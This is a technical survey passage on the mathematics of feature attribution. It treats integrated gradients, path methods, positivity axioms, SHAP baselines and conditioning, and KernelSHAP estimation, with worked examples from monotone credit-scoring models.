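The same argument also limits the size of an attribution. If the slope of f in feature i stays between c and d throughout the box, then f − c·xi and d·xi − f are both monotone in feature i, so the attribution per unit change in feature i must also lie between c and d. For x1·x2² on the unit square, the slope in feature 1 is x2², which lies between 0 and 1. The looping path's attribution of −2/3 to feature 1 is outside this range.

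### Networks with kinks

Many neural networks use the ReLU, a unit that returns its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. Its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, which makes a kink. Networks that take maximums have the same kinks, because max(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 − x2) + x2. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's version of the theorem for such networks adds the condition that the paths in the average spend no time on the kinks, except for a set of paths with probability zero. The network's attributions, where they exist, are then the same average over paths that the rule uses for analytic functions.

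Positivity makes this extension possible. Some analytic functions have slopes in feature i just below the network's, and others have slopes just above. By the one-feature version, feature i's attribution in the network lies between its attributions in these two kinds of function. As the approximations improve, the two bounds converge to the same value, provided the paths avoid the network's kinks.

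The lower and upper bounds on feature 1's attribution do not meet for max(x1, x2) under integrated gradients with baseline (0,0) and input (1,1). The straight line from baseline to input runs along the kink at x1 = x2, where the slope in x1 jumps from 0 to 1. On this line, a smooth function whose slope in x1 never exceeds that of max has a slope of at most 0, and one whose slope never falls below it has a slope of at least 1. The axioms therefore require only that feature 1's attribution lie between 0 and 1. Baseline Shapley avoids this problem because its paths follow the edges of the square, and it gives each feature 1/2.

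Kinks can even produce a wrong sign in practice. Common software sets the slope of a ReLU at zero to 0. Consider a network that computes

2·ReLU(x1 − x2) − 2·ReLU(x2 − x1) − x1 + 3x2

This equals x1 + x2 everywhere, so each feature should get 1 between (0,0) and (1,1). On the straight line between those points, both ReLUs receive zero, so the software takes their gradients as zero and reports −1 and 3, which still add up to the correct total. A network this contrived is unlikely to arise in training, but the example shows that the theorem applies to the exact integral and not to every program that approximates it.

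### Singling out integrated gradients

Many rules satisfy the four axioms. Schut and colleagues' method, Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley, takes the features in random order, m at a time, and moves each group along a straight line. With m = 1 it is baseline Shapley, and when m is the number of features it is integrated gradients. Every order gives a monotone path, so every choice of m guarantees non-negative attributions on monotone functions. Schut and colleagues also prove that symmetry and affine scale invariance hold for every m.

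Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give four sets of conditions that only integrated gradients meets. They differ in whether they assume non-negative attributions or imply them.

| Conditions | Source of the sign guarantee |
|---|---|
| A single monotone path, symmetry and affine scale invariance | The assumption that the path is monotone |
| Completeness, linearity, affine scale invariance, proportionality and non-decreasing positivity | The axiom itself |
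| Completeness, linearity, dummy and symmetric monotonicity | Symmetric monotonicity |
| Fixed attributions for products of powers, and continuity | The fixed attributions, extended by continuity |

Deriving the first set's monotone path from axioms requires the path theorem, which in turn requires positivity. The third and fourth sets, as listed, apply to analytic functions. For networks with kinks, the third set needs either positivity or a version of symmetric monotonicity that uses small steps instead of slopes.

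In the second set, positivity also makes the dummy axiom unnecessary. An example is feature 2's attribution in x1³, with baseline (0,0) and input (1,1). For any small positive ε, (x1 + ε·x2)³ − x1³ never decreases as either feature increases, so feature 2's attribution in x1³ is at most its attribution in (x1 + ε·x2)³. Proportionality and a change of units make the latter attribution equal to ε(1 + ε)², which approaches zero as ε does. Feature 2's attribution in x1³ cannot be negative, so it must be zero.

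The third set builds on a simpler axiom, monotonicity, which compares two functions f and g. If the slope of f in feature i is nowhere greater than that of g, feature i's per-unit attribution must be no greater in f than in g. A feature that has not changed must get zero. If f is zero everywhere, this axiom becomes the sign guarantee for g. Conversely, for linear rules with dummy, applying the one-feature version of positivity to g − f gives monotonicity, so the two conditions are equivalent for these rules. Baseline Shapley satisfies both.

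Symmetric monotonicity extends the comparison to two different features. For f = x1·x2² and g = x2³/3, again from (0,0) to (1,1), the slope of f in feature 1 and the slope of g in feature 2 are both x2², so the two attributions must be equal. Feature 2 gets all of g's change, which is 1/3, so feature 1 must get 1/3 in f. Integrated gradients also gives 1/3, but baseline Shapley gives 1/2. The general proof repeats this step, moving one power at a time from one feature to another until it reaches a function whose attributions are already known. It then approximates the slopes of other functions by polynomials.

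A defender of baseline Shapley could reject the comparison between f and g, since it is not obvious that a rule should treat them alike. In f, feature 1's slope depends on how far feature 2 has moved, whereas in g, feature 2's slope depends on how far feature 2 itself has moved.

The fourth set starts with a condition on products of powers. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use the function (x1 − x'1)^100 · (x2 − x'2), with both features 2 above their baseline values, so the output rises by 2^101. Baseline Shapley splits this increase equally between the features, which they call naive given the function's structure. Their condition divides it in proportion to the powers, so feature 1 gets 100/101 of the total. They add a continuity condition, which requires the attributions of a function's Taylor polynomials to approach those of the function. Together, the two conditions determine the rule for every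 analytic function.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that any single attribution method is best. They use the extra axioms to help judge where integrated gradients is preferable, and concede that proportionality at first looks more sensible in cost sharing than in machine learning.

### An argument from interpretability research

Researchers studying the internals of neural networks have relied on the path theorem without its sign condition. Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a post from an AI safety organisation, defends integrated gradients as a measure of how strongly features in one layer of a network affect features in the next. It states that the path theorem follows from implementation invariance, completeness, dummy and linearity, citing both Friedman and Sundararajan et al. These four axioms do not imply that a rule is an average of monotone paths, as the looping paths show.

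The post then adds a fifth requirement, about coordinates. The values in a hidden layer form a vector, which one can describe in any rotated set of axes. If one axis points along the vector, that axis should get all the attribution and the others none. This requirement can exclude a monotone path only if the path rotates with the axes. If the rule instead chose a new monotone path in the rotated axes, the other coordinates would start and end at zero, so they could not move and would always get no attribution.

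The post sketches a proof that only the straight line passes. In two dimensions, let u measure distance along the vector and w distance to the side, and take the function u·e^(−λw²), with λ positive. On a path from (0,0) to (L,0), u's attribution is the integral of e^(−λw²) as u changes. A path that is monotone in the original axes never moves backwards in u, so the integral is at most L, and equals L only if the path stays on the line. Any other path leaves w a positive attribution, and averaging over paths cannot cancel it because no monotone path gives w a negative attribution.

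Apollo Research states this last step as a general fact about monotone paths. It is false in general, because functions can decrease, but the integral shows that it holds for this function. The step fails if paths may double back. For example, one path could go up to (0,h), across to (L,h) and down to (L,0). Another could go straight to (L,0), follow the first path in reverse to (0,0), and go straight to (L,0) again. Averaging their attributions equally gives the straight path's attributions for every function, although neither path is straight. Adding non-decreasing positivity to the list repairs both steps, because it makes the rule an average of monotone paths and rules out this kind of cancellation.

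The post also states completeness as requiring the attributions to sum to the output itself. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that this version, which has no baseline, contradicts the dummy axiom. If a function always returns 5, no feature affects it, so the dummy axiom makes every attribution zero and the sum cannot be 5. Apollo Research avoids the contradiction by measuring activations relative to a baseline, but admits it has no principled way to choose one.

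The researchers combine attributions across many inputs by squaring them, averaging the squares and taking the square root. This discards the signs, so an attribution with the wrong sign would not stand out. For x1·x2², the looping path would make feature 1 look twice as influential as integrated gradients does, at 2/3 instead of 1/3.

### The objection to completeness

A commenter on the post rejected a different axiom, completeness. They did not think attributions need it, and doubted that any sensible method could satisfy it. The authors replied by asking whether the commenter was equally sceptical of Shapley values in coalition games. The authors argued that attributions should be normalised and that numbers without some bound hardly count as attributions, though they said they were not confident of this.

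Completeness and positivity together provide that bound. With completeness alone, the looping paths can give x1·x2 arbitrarily large attributions that still sum to 1. If a function never falls from baseline to input, positivity makes every attribution at least zero, so none can exceed the total. The reply is therefore a better argument for the two axioms together than for completeness alone.

Some evidence also supports the commenter. Schut and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Bilodeau and colleagues that rules with both completeness and linearity can do no better than random guessing on some tasks, including recourse, which asks how to change an input to get a different output. Schut and colleagues answer that their method, which has both properties, does well on another test. In that test, they delete the pixels with the highest attributions and measure how quickly the network's output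 falls.

A method that gives up both properties can produce scores whose signs mean nothing. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) scores the parts of a language model and uses the scores only to decide which parts enter a mask of limited size. Adding the same constant to every score can make them all positive or all negative without changing the mask. In training, the scores start at zero and their sum stays at zero, so unless every score stays at zero, some must be negative, even if every part of the model helps.

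### Whether the axiom assumes its conclusion

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn justify positivity by appealing to completeness, under which a negative attribution means that the feature contributed to a decrease in the output. If moving features towards their input values never lowers the output, no feature contributed to a decrease, so no attribution should be negative. Although positivity applies only to functions that never decrease, it determines the form a linear rule must take on all other functions.

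The positivity axiom assumes that attributions on monotone functions are non-negative, so it cannot be used to show that the standard axioms guarantee this. Deriving it from symmetric monotonicity is still circular, because positivity is the special case of symmetric monotonicity in which one of the two functions is zero. Proportionality provides better independent support because it determines the attributions of polynomials without referring to signs.

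The axiom also excludes some methods proposed for good reasons, such as Blur Integrated Gradients. That may be a small loss for image classifiers, where nobody expects the output to rise with the brightness of every pixel. In credit scoring, people do have such expectations, and a method that can violate them is hard to defend. Sarpong and Commey compare path-based methods by their paths, baselines, completeness, treatment of interactions and suitable data. Their comparison lists both Blur Integrated Gradients and integrated gradients as complete, but does not show that only integrated gradients guarantees the sign of attributions on monotone functions.

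### Paths that double back

Lundstrom and colleagues conjectured in 2022 that a path theorem might also hold without positivity if the paths may double back. Such a theorem holds for whole units on a grid, because any flow with negative weights splits into a path from baseline to input and a set of loops, and one can add the loops to paths that go around them.

With continuous features, completeness, linearity and dummy are not enough if the paths must have limited length. Let M be the rate at which feature 1's slope changes as feature 2 rises, measured at the centre of the unit square. Consider the rule

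A_1 = IG_1 + M

A_2 = IG_2 − M

The rule is complete because the corrections cancel, and linear because M is linear in f. If f ignores either feature, M is zero, so the rule also satisfies the dummy axiom. For f = x1·x2, M is 1 and the attributions are 3/2 and −1/2.

No average of paths of limited length can reproduce this rule, because such a path can give a feature at most the path's length times the steepest slope in that feature. For x1·sin(N·(x2 − 1/2)), the slope in feature 1 never exceeds 1 in size, but M equals N, which can be as large as we like. Without the limit on length, some averages again fail to converge. The conjecture therefore needs a further axiom, such as requiring that functions with nearly equal slopes get nearly equal attributions. This would exclude the rule above without restricting signs, and it would still allow the looping paths that give negative attributions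 on monotone functions.

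## SHAP's missing features and estimation, 2017 to 2026

SHAP, the attribution method that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, gives each feature its Shapley value in a coalition game built from the model. Shapley values are never negative when the game is monotone, but a monotone model can produce a game that is not. The worth of a coalition S represents the model's output when we know only the features in S. Since the model cannot run with gaps in its input, the user must choose what replaces the absent features. According to Sarpong and Commey, this choice is often the most consequential one in Shapley-based attribution.

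The simplest option is to take the absent values from a single baseline, which gives baseline Shapley. Its attributions cannot be negative if the model is monotone and no feature is below its baseline value. One can instead average the output over many baselines, or over the cases in the data that match the input on the features in S, but neither option has the same guarantee.

Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness theorem does not settle the matter, because its conditions concern the game, not the model. Their main condition, consistency, applies Young's requirement to pairs of models, so a feature's attribution can be lower in one model than in another only if at least one of its marginal contributions is lower. They claimed that consistency makes symmetry redundant, but Sundararajan and Najmi, and later van Batenburg (2025) in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, gave counterexamples.

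The sign guarantee also requires symmetry. Suppose a rule computes the Shapley values, then adds 1 to feature 1 and subtracts 1 from feature 2 for every model. This changes neither the total nor any comparison between models, so the rule is complete and consistent. Yet it gives feature 2 a value of −1 in a constant model.

### Many baselines

When no single baseline is an obvious choice, users can supply a sample of data points as baselines and average over them. The worth of S is then the average of f(x_S; x'_rest) over the baselines x', minus the average of f(x'), where x'_rest holds the baseline values of the features outside S. This game is the average of the single-baseline games. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) notes that, by linearity, the averaged game's Shapley values are the averages of the baseline Shapley values.

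Lundstrom and colleagues extend non-decreasing positivity to this setting by requiring that no attribution be negative if f is non-decreasing from every possible baseline to the input. Under baseline Shapley, a single feature's attribution cannot be negative if f is monotone in that feature and no baseline has a higher value of it than the input. With a sample of 100 customers as baselines, missed payments meets this condition only for a customer who has missed at least as many as every one of the 100.

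Being above average is not enough. Suppose a risk score is the square of the number of missed payments, and that 90% of customers have missed none and 10% have missed ten. The mean is 1, so a customer with two missed payments is above it. But their score is 4 and the average score is 10, so their attribution is

4 − 10 = −6

If we instead used the mean of the baselines as a single baseline, the attribution would be 4 − 1 = 3. Both numbers are correct. The customer's score is higher than that of someone with the average number of missed payments, but lower than the average score, because the few customers with ten missed payments pull that average up.

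The curvature of the function causes the difference. When f is a sum of one-feature functions, the attribution of feature i is fi(xi) minus the average of fi over the baselines. If fi never falls and is concave, so that each further unit adds less, that average is at most the value of fi at the mean, and an above-average xi cannot get a negative attribution. If fi is convex, the average can be higher than the value of fi at the mean, so an xi slightly above the mean can get a negative attribution even if fi never falls.

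An example from Sundararajan and Najmi shows that a steeper function can lower a feature's attribution. The feature takes the values 1, 2 and 3 with equal probability, independently of the other feature, and the input value is 2. Its attribution is about 0.03 if it enters the function as a square root and 0 if it enters unchanged. Squaring it makes the function steeper still and lowers the attribution to 4 − 14/3, or about −0.67.

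Sundararajan and Najmi point out that averaging preserves demand monotonicity, so in an increasing model a feature's attribution still doesn't fall when its value rises. In the missed-payments example, the attribution rises from −6 at two missed payments to −1 at three and 6 at four. It changes sign at √10, about 3.2, even though missed payments are the only feature in the model.

The attributions also depend on whether we draw each baseline as a whole data point or draw its features independently. Sundararajan and Najmi consider f = x1·x2 at (1,1), when half the data points are (0,0) and half are (1,1). If we draw whole points, the average output is 0.5, and each feature gets 0.25. If we draw the features independently, the average output is 0.25, and each feature gets 0.375. Neither attribution can be negative here, because no baseline value is above 1. Correlation between features in the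 baselines changes the size of the attributions, but the condition for a feature's sign depends only on that feature's highest baseline value.

### Filling in from correlated features

The third option fills in absent features with values that are likely given the features present. The worth of S is the conditional expectation of the output given the features in S, minus the output's overall average. Sundararajan and Najmi prove that this gives the same result as averaging over baselines if the features are independent. If they are correlated, a monotone model can produce a game that is not monotone.

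An example is f = x1 + 0.1·x2, where each feature is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. When x2 is 1, x1 is 1 in only 10% of cases. The table shows the calculation at the input (1,1), before subtracting the worth of the empty coalition.

| Absent features take | No feature known | Only x1 known | Only x2 known | Both known | Attribution of x1 | Attribution of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values from the baseline (0,0) | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
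| Independent average values | 0.55 | 1.05 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Values expected given the known feature | 0.55 | 1.01 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.68 | −0.13 |

In the last row, learning that x2 is 1 lowers the expected output from 0.55 to 0.2, because x1 is then probably 0. If we already know x1, learning x2 raises the expected output by 0.09. The attribution of x2 is the average of −0.35 and 0.09.

A weaker negative correlation can also make the attribution negative. If q is the proportion of cases with x2 = 1 that also have x1 = 1, the attribution of x2 is (0.9q − 0.35)/2. This is negative whenever q is below about 39%; if the features were independent, q would be 50%. A positive correlation makes the attribution too large. When q is 90%, x2 gets 0.23, more than twice the most it can add to the output.

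A reasonable argument for the negative number is that someone who knew only that x2 was 1 would be right to expect a lower output, because x1 tends to be lower when x2 is 1. On this reading, an attribution measures how much learning a feature's value should change our expectation of the output, so it can be negative even if the feature itself doesn't lower the output. The argument against it is that raising x2 from 0 to 1 always adds 0.1 to the output, so a person who read −0.13 as advice and changed x2 to 0 would get a lower score.

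The same thing happens to features that the model ignores. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) uses f = x1 with two correlated binary features. With the same 10% figure, x2 gets −0.2 at (1,1) under the conditional expectation and 0 when we average over baselines. As in coalition games, a rule that violates the dummy axiom gives the wrong sign for some function, because an ignored feature with a nonzero attribution in f gets the opposite attribution in −f, which also ignores it.

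This argument depends on linearity. The conditional version is linear if every function's game includes all the features and the data stay the same. Sundararajan and Najmi say the conditional version can violate linearity, but their example leaves a feature out of the game when the function ignores it.

Sparse data make this problem worse. Sundararajan and Najmi observe that if no other data point shares any of the input's feature values, any single feature identifies the input. Every non-empty coalition then has the same worth, so all features get equal attributions, even if the model ignores most of them. They trained a linear model to predict diabetes progression from ten features of 442 patients. The model used only body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement, all with positive coefficients, but the conditional version still gave non-zero attributions to the other seven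 features.

Adding a little noise to the data would make every value unique, so each of the ten features would get a tenth of the difference between the patient's prediction and the average. A patient with a high body mass index but a below-average prediction would then get a negative attribution for body mass index, even though the model is monotone. Sundararajan and Najmi tried matching on values that are close instead of identical, which helps, but they found no clear way to decide how close the values should be.

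### Which question the user is asking

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that averaging over baselines is true to the model, conditioning is true to the data, and neither is better in general. In their comparisons, one does better on credit risk and the other on biological discovery. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) recommends averaging over baselines for a loan applicant who wants to know which features directly raise the chance of approval.

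An auditor may instead want an attribution that can give credit to a feature the model does not use. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) discusses redlining, in which a lender discriminates through a stand-in for race, such as an applicant's neighbourhood. A model can still treat races differently even if it never receives race as an input, and a conditional attribution can reveal this by giving credit to race. The same paper calls the choice between conditioning and averaging over baselines a catch-22, because conditioning requires a further model of how the features are related, while averaging over baselines runs the model on combinations of values that may never occur.

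Those unrealistic combinations can also make an attribution negative if the model is monotone only on realistic inputs. This cannot happen if the model is monotone everywhere and the input is at or above every baseline.

In *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) object to conditioning because it ignores the direction of causation. In their example, X1 influences X2 but not the reverse. Suppose X2 is the sum of X1 and an independent amount, each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Learning that X2 is 0.8 lowers the expected value of X1 from 0.5 to 0.4, so conditioning attributes part of X1's effect to X2.

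The interpretation of the −0.13 also depends on why x1 and x2 are correlated. If x2 is a drug that lowers x1, giving someone the drug lowers the expected output from 0.55 to 0.2. The negative attribution then reflects a real effect, although it comes from the drug's action on x1 and not from the model's response to x2. If instead a common cause drives both features, as in the example from *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, changing x2 does not change x1. The data alone may not distinguish the two cases, since both can produce the same correlation.

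### Fitting the values by regression

Even when the game is monotone, an estimate of its Shapley values can have the wrong sign. Exact calculation from the formula requires the worth of all 2^n coalitions, more than a billion for 30 features. KernelSHAP, an estimation method from the 2017 paper, turns the problem into a regression. It looks for numbers φ_1, ..., φ_n that make the sum of each coalition's φ_i as close as possible to its worth. It minimises

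Σ π(s) · [v(S) − Σ φ_i]²

where the outer sum runs over the coalitions other than the empty one and N, the inner sum runs over the members of S, and the φ_i of all players must sum to v(N). The weight of a coalition with s members is

π(s) = (n − 1) / [m_s · s · (n − s)]

where m_s is the number of coalitions of that size. van Batenburg gives a full proof that the solution is the Shapley value when the regression uses every coalition.

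The sign depends on the weights. Consider a four-player majority game in which a coalition is worth 1 if it contains at least two of players 2, 3 and 4, and 0 otherwise, so player 1 has no effect. If we weight all coalitions equally but still require completeness, the best fit gives −1/8 to player 1 and 3/8 to each of the others. KernelSHAP's weights give 0 to player 1 and 1/3 to each of the others.

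Without completeness, equal weights don't cause this problem, because the regression with a constant term gives the Banzhaf value. In the majority game, the Banzhaf value is 0 for player 1 and 1/2 for each of the other three players, a total of 3/2. Completeness requires a total of 1, so the fit subtracts 1/8 from every player, which leaves player 1 with −1/8.

The b_s criterion from coalition games, under which no b_s may exceed 1, shows that other weights have the same problem. Let w_s be the weight on a coalition of size s, and let c_s be the number of ways to choose s − 1 players from n − 2. Solving the regression gives

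b_s = (n − 1) · c_s · w_s / Σ c_t · w_t

where the sum runs over sizes t from 1 to n − 1. For four players and equal weights, b_1, b_2 and b_3 are 3/4, 3/2 and 3/4, and the majority game is the one that exposes b_2. Whatever the weights, these n − 1 numbers add up to n − 1, so their average is exactly 1. Unless they all equal 1, at least one is larger, and some monotone game has a negative value. They all equal 1 only if w_s is proportional to 1/c_s, as KernelSHAP's weights are. Among complete regressions whose weights depend only on coalition size, KernelSHAP's is therefore the only one that guarantees the sign.

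### Sampling coalitions

With many features, KernelSHAP cannot evaluate every coalition within its budget. *RelShap* (2026) describes the usual procedure in this case. The algorithm evaluates all coalitions of a given size where the budget allows and draws others at random, favouring very small and very large ones. When the algorithm uses only some coalitions, the proof that the regression gives the Shapley value no longer applies, and neither does the sign guarantee.

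Suppose a three-player game is worth 1 whenever player 2 or player 3 is present. If the sample contains only the coalitions {2} and {3}, the regression fits both perfectly by giving players 2 and 3 a value of 1 each. The values must sum to 1, so player 1 gets −1 despite contributing nothing, and this error can't be detected from the fit.

Covert and Lee proposed pairing each sampled coalition with its complement, the players it leaves out. Here the complements are {1,3} and {1,2}, both also worth 1. The four coalitions together give the Shapley values, which are 1/2 each for players 2 and 3 and 0 for player 1. *Shapley Values* (2025) proves that paired sampling makes KernelSHAP more accurate and reports very accurate estimates from 256 samples in one example. *Adalina* (2026) finds that pairing reduces the error of related estimators only under a condition on the worths of coalitions and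 their complements. When the condition fails, pairing can increase the error.

Pairing doesn't guarantee the sign either. Suppose a game with ten players is worth 1 whenever any of players 2 to 10 is present, and we use only the coalitions with one or nine members. This sample includes the complement of each of its coalitions, and these coalitions have the largest weights. The regression first gives player 1 a credit of 0 and each other player 1/2, the average of the 1 that player adds to the empty coalition and the 0 they add to the other nine players. These credits sum to 4.5, but completeness requires a sum of 1, so the regression subtracts 0.35 from every player. Player 1 ends up with −0.35 and the others with 0.15 each.

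Averaging over randomly drawn orders of arrival avoids this error. Every draw gives a player one of their actual marginal contributions, so no estimate in a monotone game can be negative, and a player who contributes nothing gets exactly zero. When the game is an average over baselines, the two worths in each marginal contribution must use the same baselines. Otherwise, sampling noise could make the difference negative.

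*LandscapeSHAP* (Milićević, 2026) uses sampled orders to explain models trained on topological features, which describe the shape of data. Its error bound implies that if no marginal contribution exceeds 1 in absolute value, about 2,950 orders are enough to bring a player's estimate within 0.05 of the true value with 95% probability. The method starts from games in which a coalition's worth is the k-th largest of its members' heights at one point. Adding a member never lowers that height, so these games are monotone and their Shapley values are never negative. A linear model's attributions are sums of these Shapley values multiplied by the model's coefficients, so a negative attribution can come only from a negative coefficient.

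### Importance across a whole dataset

Other games measure how much a feature matters over a whole population instead of explaining one prediction. In a common version, the worth of S is the share of the output's variance that S explains, which is the variance of the conditional expectation given S divided by the total variance. The Shapley values of this game are called Shapley effects. *Regional Explanations* (2026) contrasts this game, which is monotone and has no negative Shapley values, with the conditional game for a single prediction, whose Shapley values can be negative.

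Adding a feature never lowers explained variance, because the new best prediction equals the old one plus a correction uncorrelated with it, so the two variances add. In the earlier example, the expected output is 0.2 when x2 is 1 and 0.9 when x2 is 0. Both differ from the average of 0.55, so x2 is informative at either value, and a fall below the average adds as much to explained variance as an equal rise. The Shapley effect of x2 is about 29% of the variance, although its attribution at (1,1) was −0.13.

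*Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) measures the worth of a feature set S as the negative of the expected squared error in predicting the model's output from the features in S. This differs only by a constant from the variance explained, so again no Shapley value is negative. A value of zero means that adding the feature never changes the prediction, whichever other features are already known.

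Researchers who fit a new regression model for each set of features can score each model by R², which does not fall when a least-squares model gains a predictor. *Variable Importance in Generalized Linear Models* (2026) also considers the log-likelihood, which is generally not zero for a model without predictors. The values therefore do not add up to the full model's log-likelihood, but their signs are unaffected, because each marginal contribution is the difference between two log-likelihoods and the nonzero starting level cancels.

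Shapley effects also give credit to features that the model ignores. If f = x1, the ignored feature x2 in the example gets 32% of the variance because it helps predict x1. *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (2026) treats this credit as undesirable. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) lists it as a limitation and also notes that Shapley effects cannot separate the effects of interaction from those of correlation.

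*Stability Bands for Feature Attribution* (2026) defines a game on the variance of predictions that gives zero to features the model ignores, but its shares can be negative. For a linear model, the worth of a set of features S is the variance of the part of the prediction that comes from S, with the other features held at their averages. A feature's value is its coefficient times its covariance with the output. In the example, x2 gets about −8% of the variance and x1 gets 108%. The model is monotone, but x2 tends to be high when x1 is low, so including x2 makes the predictions vary less.

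For the same model and the same correlated data, conditioning gives x2 a negative attribution at (1,1) but a positive share of the variance, while averaging over baselines does the reverse.

A game based on prediction error can also give a feature a negative value when a trained model uses that feature badly. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) defines a feature's relevance as the increase in the lowest achievable error when the feature is removed. This cannot be negative, because a model with access to the feature can always ignore it. A particular trained model may not ignore it, though. Suppose the true outcome is x1 but the model predicts x1 + x2, where the features are independent and each has a variance of 1. If the worth of a coalition is minus the expected squared error in predicting the outcome, with absent features averaged out, x2 gets −1. The model is monotone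 in x2, and the negative value correctly shows that x2 makes its predictions worse.

A Shapley value of zero is also hard to interpret when a game is not monotone. In a monotone game, a player with a value of zero contributes nothing to any coalition, because the Shapley weights are all positive and no contribution is negative. *Dimensions of Power* (2026) gives a non-monotone game with three features in which one feature has a value of zero because its positive contribution to the empty coalition exactly offsets its negative contribution to the coalition of the other two.

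## Attributions for models known to be monotone, 2023 to 2026

Lenders often build credit models so that the predicted risk of default never falls as the number of missed payments rises. Without this constraint, a model may predict lower risk for more missed payments over part of the range, for instance because few borrowers in the data have missed many. Some applicants could then look safer by missing another payment, which would be unfair to those who paid on time. Lenders in the United States must also explain why they refuse credit. If the explanation of a monotone model gave missed payments a negative share of the default risk, the applicant would conclude that missing them had helped, which the lender designed the model to prevent.

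Chen (2023), in *Can I Trust the Explanations?*, asks whether attributions for a monotone model agree with what its designers already know. Baseline Shapley and integrated gradients both give attributions with the expected sign, as long as no feature is below its baseline value. But designers may also know which of two features matters more, and the two rules differ in whether they respect that knowledge.

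### Which of two features matters more

A payment more than two months late should raise the risk of default more than one that is one to two months late, whatever the rest of the borrower's record looks like. Chen calls this strong pairwise monotonicity. A function f is strongly monotone in feature β over feature γ if, with the other features fixed,

f(x_β + c, x_γ) ≥ f(x_β, x_γ + c)

at every point and for every positive c. Weak pairwise monotonicity requires this only at points where x_β = x_γ. Chen's example is admission to a graduate programme in science. An applicant with equal maths and verbal scores gains more from extra points in maths, but one with a strong maths score and a very weak verbal score may gain more from extra verbal points.

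Chen expects the per-unit attributions to follow the same order. The table shows which rules guarantee this, along with the two conditions on a single feature. The table applies when both features are above their baseline values.

| What we know about the model | What we expect of the attributions | Baseline Shapley | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotone in feature β | β's attribution is not negative | Yes | Yes |
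| Monotone in feature β | β's attribution does not fall as β rises | Yes | No |
| Weakly monotone in β over γ | β gets at least as much per unit as γ if their inputs and baselines are equal | Yes | Yes |
| Strongly monotone in β over γ | β gets at least as much per unit as γ | No | Yes |

Integrated gradients passes the last test because its per-unit attribution is the average slope along the straight line from baseline to input. If the slope in β is at least the slope in γ at every point, the same is true of the averages. Baseline Shapley fails because it measures the two features' effects at different points. Chen's counterexample is f = log(1 + 10x1 + 9x2), with baseline (0,0) and input (4,1). Each unit of feature 1 increases f more than a unit of feature 2 would at the same point.

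| | Feature 1 (4 units) | Feature 2 (1 unit) |
|---|---|---|
| Increase if this feature moves first | log 41 = 3.71 | log 10 = 2.30 |
| Increase if it moves second | log 50 − log 10 = 1.61 | log 50 − log 41 = 0.20 |
| Baseline Shapley | 2.66 | 1.25 |
| Baseline Shapley per unit | 0.67 | 1.25 |
| Integrated gradients | 3.19 | 0.72 |
| Integrated gradients per unit | 0.80 | 0.72 |

The function is steepest near zero, so when feature 2 moves first, its one-unit change falls on the steepest part, whereas feature 1's gains are spread over four units. Chen warns that if the features are payments with longer and shorter delays, a customer could conclude that the longer delays matter less.

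This would happen only if the customer divided by the number of payments. Feature 1 still has the larger total attribution. Chen and Guo prove that baseline Shapley gives β at least as large a total attribution as γ whenever moving only β from baseline to input gives at least as high an output as moving only γ, whatever the values of the other features. In the example, moving only feature 1 gives 3.71 and moving only feature 2 gives 2.30.

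The weak version depends on the choice of baseline. Take f = 4.5x1 − x1² + 4x2 − x2², with both features between 0 and 2. At the input (2,2) with baseline (0,0), the attributions are 5 and 4, in the expected order. With baseline (1,0), they are 1.5 and 4, so feature 1 gets 1.5 per unit of change and feature 2 gets 2. Since f is a sum of single-feature functions, any rule that satisfies completeness, linearity and dummy gives these numbers. In the admissions example, a baseline of typical admitted students, who are already good at maths, could likewise make verbal skills look more important.

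Chen concludes that neither rule passes every test and that researchers should modify them or find new ones. Friedman and Moulin's theorem implies that any rule that passed every test would have to give up additivity, completeness or dummy. Suppose a function is strongly monotone in β over γ and also in γ over β. A unit of either feature then has the same effect, so the function depends on the two only through their sum, and the last test requires equal attributions per unit. This requirement is average cost pricing, and no additive rule with completeness and dummy can satisfy both it and demand monotonicity.

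Chen suggests that demand monotonicity matters less if the baseline is the borrower's own earlier record. Integrated gradients gives zero attribution to features that have not changed since that record, so if one feature has risen and the rest are unchanged, it gets the whole increase in the output. This explains why the output has risen since the earlier record, but explaining why it is high at all still requires the original baseline.

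### Tests on credit data

Chen tested both rules on a public credit dataset from Kaggle. The models use nine features to predict whether a borrower will fall at least 90 days behind on a payment. Three of the features count past payments that were 30 to 59, 60 to 89, and 90 or more days late. Chen left out age to avoid discrimination and capped the counts at four.

One model was an ordinary neural network with a single hidden layer of ten units. The other summed the outputs of several smaller networks, one for the three counts together and one for each remaining feature. Chen constrained this second model to be monotone in all three counts and strongly monotone in longer delays over shorter ones. Both models ranked a borrower who later defaulted above one who did not about 80% of the time, so the constraints reduced accuracy little or not at all on this measure.

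The first test used the unconstrained network, a baseline of zero for every feature, and a borrower with three payments at least 90 days late and one in each of the other two groups. Both rules gave all three counts positive attributions, but integrated gradients gave less per payment to those at least 90 days late than to those 60 to 89 days late. That cannot happen in a strongly monotone model, so the network must violate strong monotonicity somewhere on the line from baseline to input. Baseline Shapley showed the same pattern, but it can do so even when the model is strongly monotone, as the logarithm example shows.

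Chen then added one more payment that was 30 to 59 days late to this borrower's record. The predicted probability of default fell by 0.015, so the network is not monotone in the number of such payments. Both rules still gave that number a positive attribution, so the signs did not reveal the fault. The attribution fell under integrated gradients, but this can happen in a monotone model too. A fall under baseline Shapley would have proved that the network was not monotone, but the attribution rose. Baseline Shapley averages over contexts, and the extra late payment must have raised the output in enough other contexts to outweigh the fall in the borrower's actual one.

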